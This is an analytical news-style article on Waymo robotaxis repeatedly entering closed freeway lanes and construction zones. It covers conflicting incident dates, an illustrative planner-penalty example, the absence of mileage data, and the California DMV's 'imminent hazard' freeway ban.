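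In The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, a California DMV spokesman says that three cars entered a construction zone on 5 November, which the DMV elsewhere places on US Route 101 near Burlingame. In Waymo's filing, as Rivers reports it, three cars entered closed lanes on 9 November. Both dates can be right, because the filing also lists eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three of those could be the cars near Burlingame. The DMV and Waymo may also mean the same three cars, in which case one of the dates is wrong. The filing is the better source for the total of 11 incidents and for the date of the last ones, since Waymo has the cars' logs.

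On 6 November, Waymo updated its approved scope of operation to reduce its cars' exposure to closed freeway lanes, according to Boursorama's *Waymo explique que ce rappel fait suite à 11 nouveaux incidents*, a translated Reuters report. If the filing's date of 9 November is correct, the cars entered closed lanes despite both the narrower scope and the June software.

### Why the cars drove between the cones

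In its June filing to NHTSA, Waymo said the software had prioritised avoiding other dangers on the freeway over staying out of the construction zone, "and/or" had failed to recognise the zone. That wording leaves unclear how many cars had each fault. Engineers can reveal a recognition failure by replaying recorded images, but a wrong priority appears only in a reactive scene where the car has to choose between the zone and another danger.

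A passenger's account fits the idea of a wrong priority. Elliot Slade, who was riding to San Francisco in May, said the lanes were merging and "cars were all over the place" when his car sped through a construction zone with police behind it, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. A frightened passenger's account can't establish the cause, but a planner might cross a line of cones to avoid a hazard like dense merging traffic.

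The two faults can also combine. Suppose planning software gives each path a penalty and picks the path with the lowest. A lorry is squeezing into the car's lane. Staying there carries a 2 per cent chance of a collision, and a collision has a penalty of 1,000, so the penalty for staying is 20. The penalty for entering a closed lane is 10, multiplied by the probability that the lane is closed. Even if the software puts that probability at 100 per cent, the penalty for crossing the cones is only 10, so the car crosses them. Engineers then raise the closed-lane penalty to 50, and the car stays where it is. But at the next site the cones are further apart, and the software puts the probability of a closure at only 30 per cent. The penalty for crossing is now 15, less than the 20 for staying, so the car drives between the cones again.

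The numbers are invented, and Waymo's planner may not use explicit penalties like these. But they show how a fix can pass every test with clearly marked cones and still fail on a poorly marked road. Raising the penalty much further would create a different risk, because a car might then fail to cross the cones even to avoid a crash, or when an officer waves it across.

According to the filing, besides changing priorities, the June software improved recognition of construction zones and slowed the car when it detected that it might be inside one. At 65 miles an hour, a car that takes half a second to respond and brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 75 metres to stop, compared with about 25 at 35 miles an hour. Slowing down therefore protects workers much better, even though it doesn't keep the car out of the zone. Waymo also gave remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered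 a zone. Except for the better recognition, all of these changes work only if the software detects a possible problem.

### Closures that no map contains

Each remedy dealt fairly well with the kind of failure that prompted it. The Phoenix cars had missed signs for planned ramp closures, so in April Waymo improved the cars' information about closures. A month later, cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. The filing doesn't establish whether Waymo had advance notice of those closures. If Waymo had no notice, the April measures could not have prevented the incursions.

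On 6 November a Waymo car met a closure with no cones. Highway Patrol vehicles on Interstate 280 in San Francisco were making a traffic break, in which police cars slow down across the lanes to hold back the traffic behind them. The car tried to overtake them and briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it. The June software had improved the response to emergency vehicles, but only where the car detected that it might be in a construction zone. As the filing describes it, the improvement would not have applied to a traffic break on an ordinary stretch of freeway.

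Restricting the ODD has a similar limit. Waymo can remove a road from its maps for the night if it knows that a crew will close a lane there. But crews start early, finish late and move to the next stretch, and police start traffic breaks wherever they need them. Waymo hasn't published the exact limits it introduced on 6 November, so it isn't known whether the cars of 9 November met a closure that the company had no information about or one that the limits didn't cover. Either way, the narrower ODD excluded only some of the closures a car might meet. Only a ban on all freeway driving, which California and then Waymo introduced, excluded every closed freeway lane.

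It is harder to say how much testing before the launch is to blame. The first incident in the June filing came five months after passengers began riding on freeways, which suggests that a smaller test fleet could have driven for a long time without a clear incursion. A specialist at the wheel would probably have stopped most incursions early, and engineers would then have had to recognise the takeovers as signs of a serious fault. A software change in the meantime may also have made the cars worse, as with the school buses, but Waymo's filing does not link the freeway fault to a particular release.

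### Why there is no incident rate

Waymo reported 13 incidents in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. These totals don't show whether the June remedy worked, because Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of the spring, and by autumn it had a larger fleet and freeway service in two more cities. The rate of incidents per mile fell by 15 per cent if its cars drove the same freeway distance in both periods, and by 79 per cent if they drove four times as far in the autumn.

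The June filing contains no freeway mileage, and Waymo's published comparison with human drivers leaves freeways out. Without the mileage, nobody outside the company can calculate how often the cars entered closed lanes per mile in either period, or compare that rate with human drivers'. The number of closures the cars passed safely would be more useful than mileage, because a car can enter a closed lane only where there is one.

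The incidents also came in groups. Five of the six in Phoenix happened on one day, all seven in the Bay Area on another, and three of the autumn incidents on 9 November. Cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same site, so the 13 incidents in Phoenix and the Bay Area, which fell on three days, are weaker evidence of how often the fault occurs than 13 at unrelated places would be. They also show how quickly one closure that the software misinterprets can expose a road crew to several cars in succession.

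### A routine correction or an imminent hazard

Waymo and the DMV judged the same incidents very differently. Waymo called the November recalls "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach" (Engadget, *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*) and stressed that none of the 11 incidents had caused a collision or an injury. It also withdrew from freeways in its other markets, where no regulator is known to have ordered it to. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists Phoenix, Miami and Austin among the affected markets, along with the two Californian areas.

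The DMV called the freeway service an "imminent hazard", the finding that lets it restrict a permit immediately. It said the cars had repeatedly entered places where people were working, even after earlier restrictions and corrections. Its order applies to Waymo's permits for deployment and driverless testing, but not to tests with a specialist at the wheel.

The absence of injuries is weak support for Waymo's position. If each incursion had a 24 per cent chance of injuring somebody, 11 independent incursions would still all end without injury about one time in 20. The true chance is probably far lower, but 11 incidents are too few to establish that, especially since they were not independent. The DMV's case rests on the repetition. Before June it was reasonable to think that Waymo had found a fault and could correct it. By November the company had revised the software, improved its information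 about closures and narrowed the ODD, but its cars were still entering closed lanes. The DMV therefore had little reason to rely on another such assurance.

Before its cars can return, Waymo has to give the DMV evidence that they can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operational design domain. The DMV has published no pass mark. If it wanted 95 per cent confidence that a car enters fewer than one in 100 of the closures it meets, Waymo's cars would have to get through about 300 closures without an error. Those closures would have to differ in layout, lighting, traffic and the work going on behind the cones, because passing the same row of cones 300 times would mostly measure performance at one site. Some would also have to be moving closures, like the traffic break on Interstate 280. Rivers reported on 30 November that Waymo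 was still working on a remedy.
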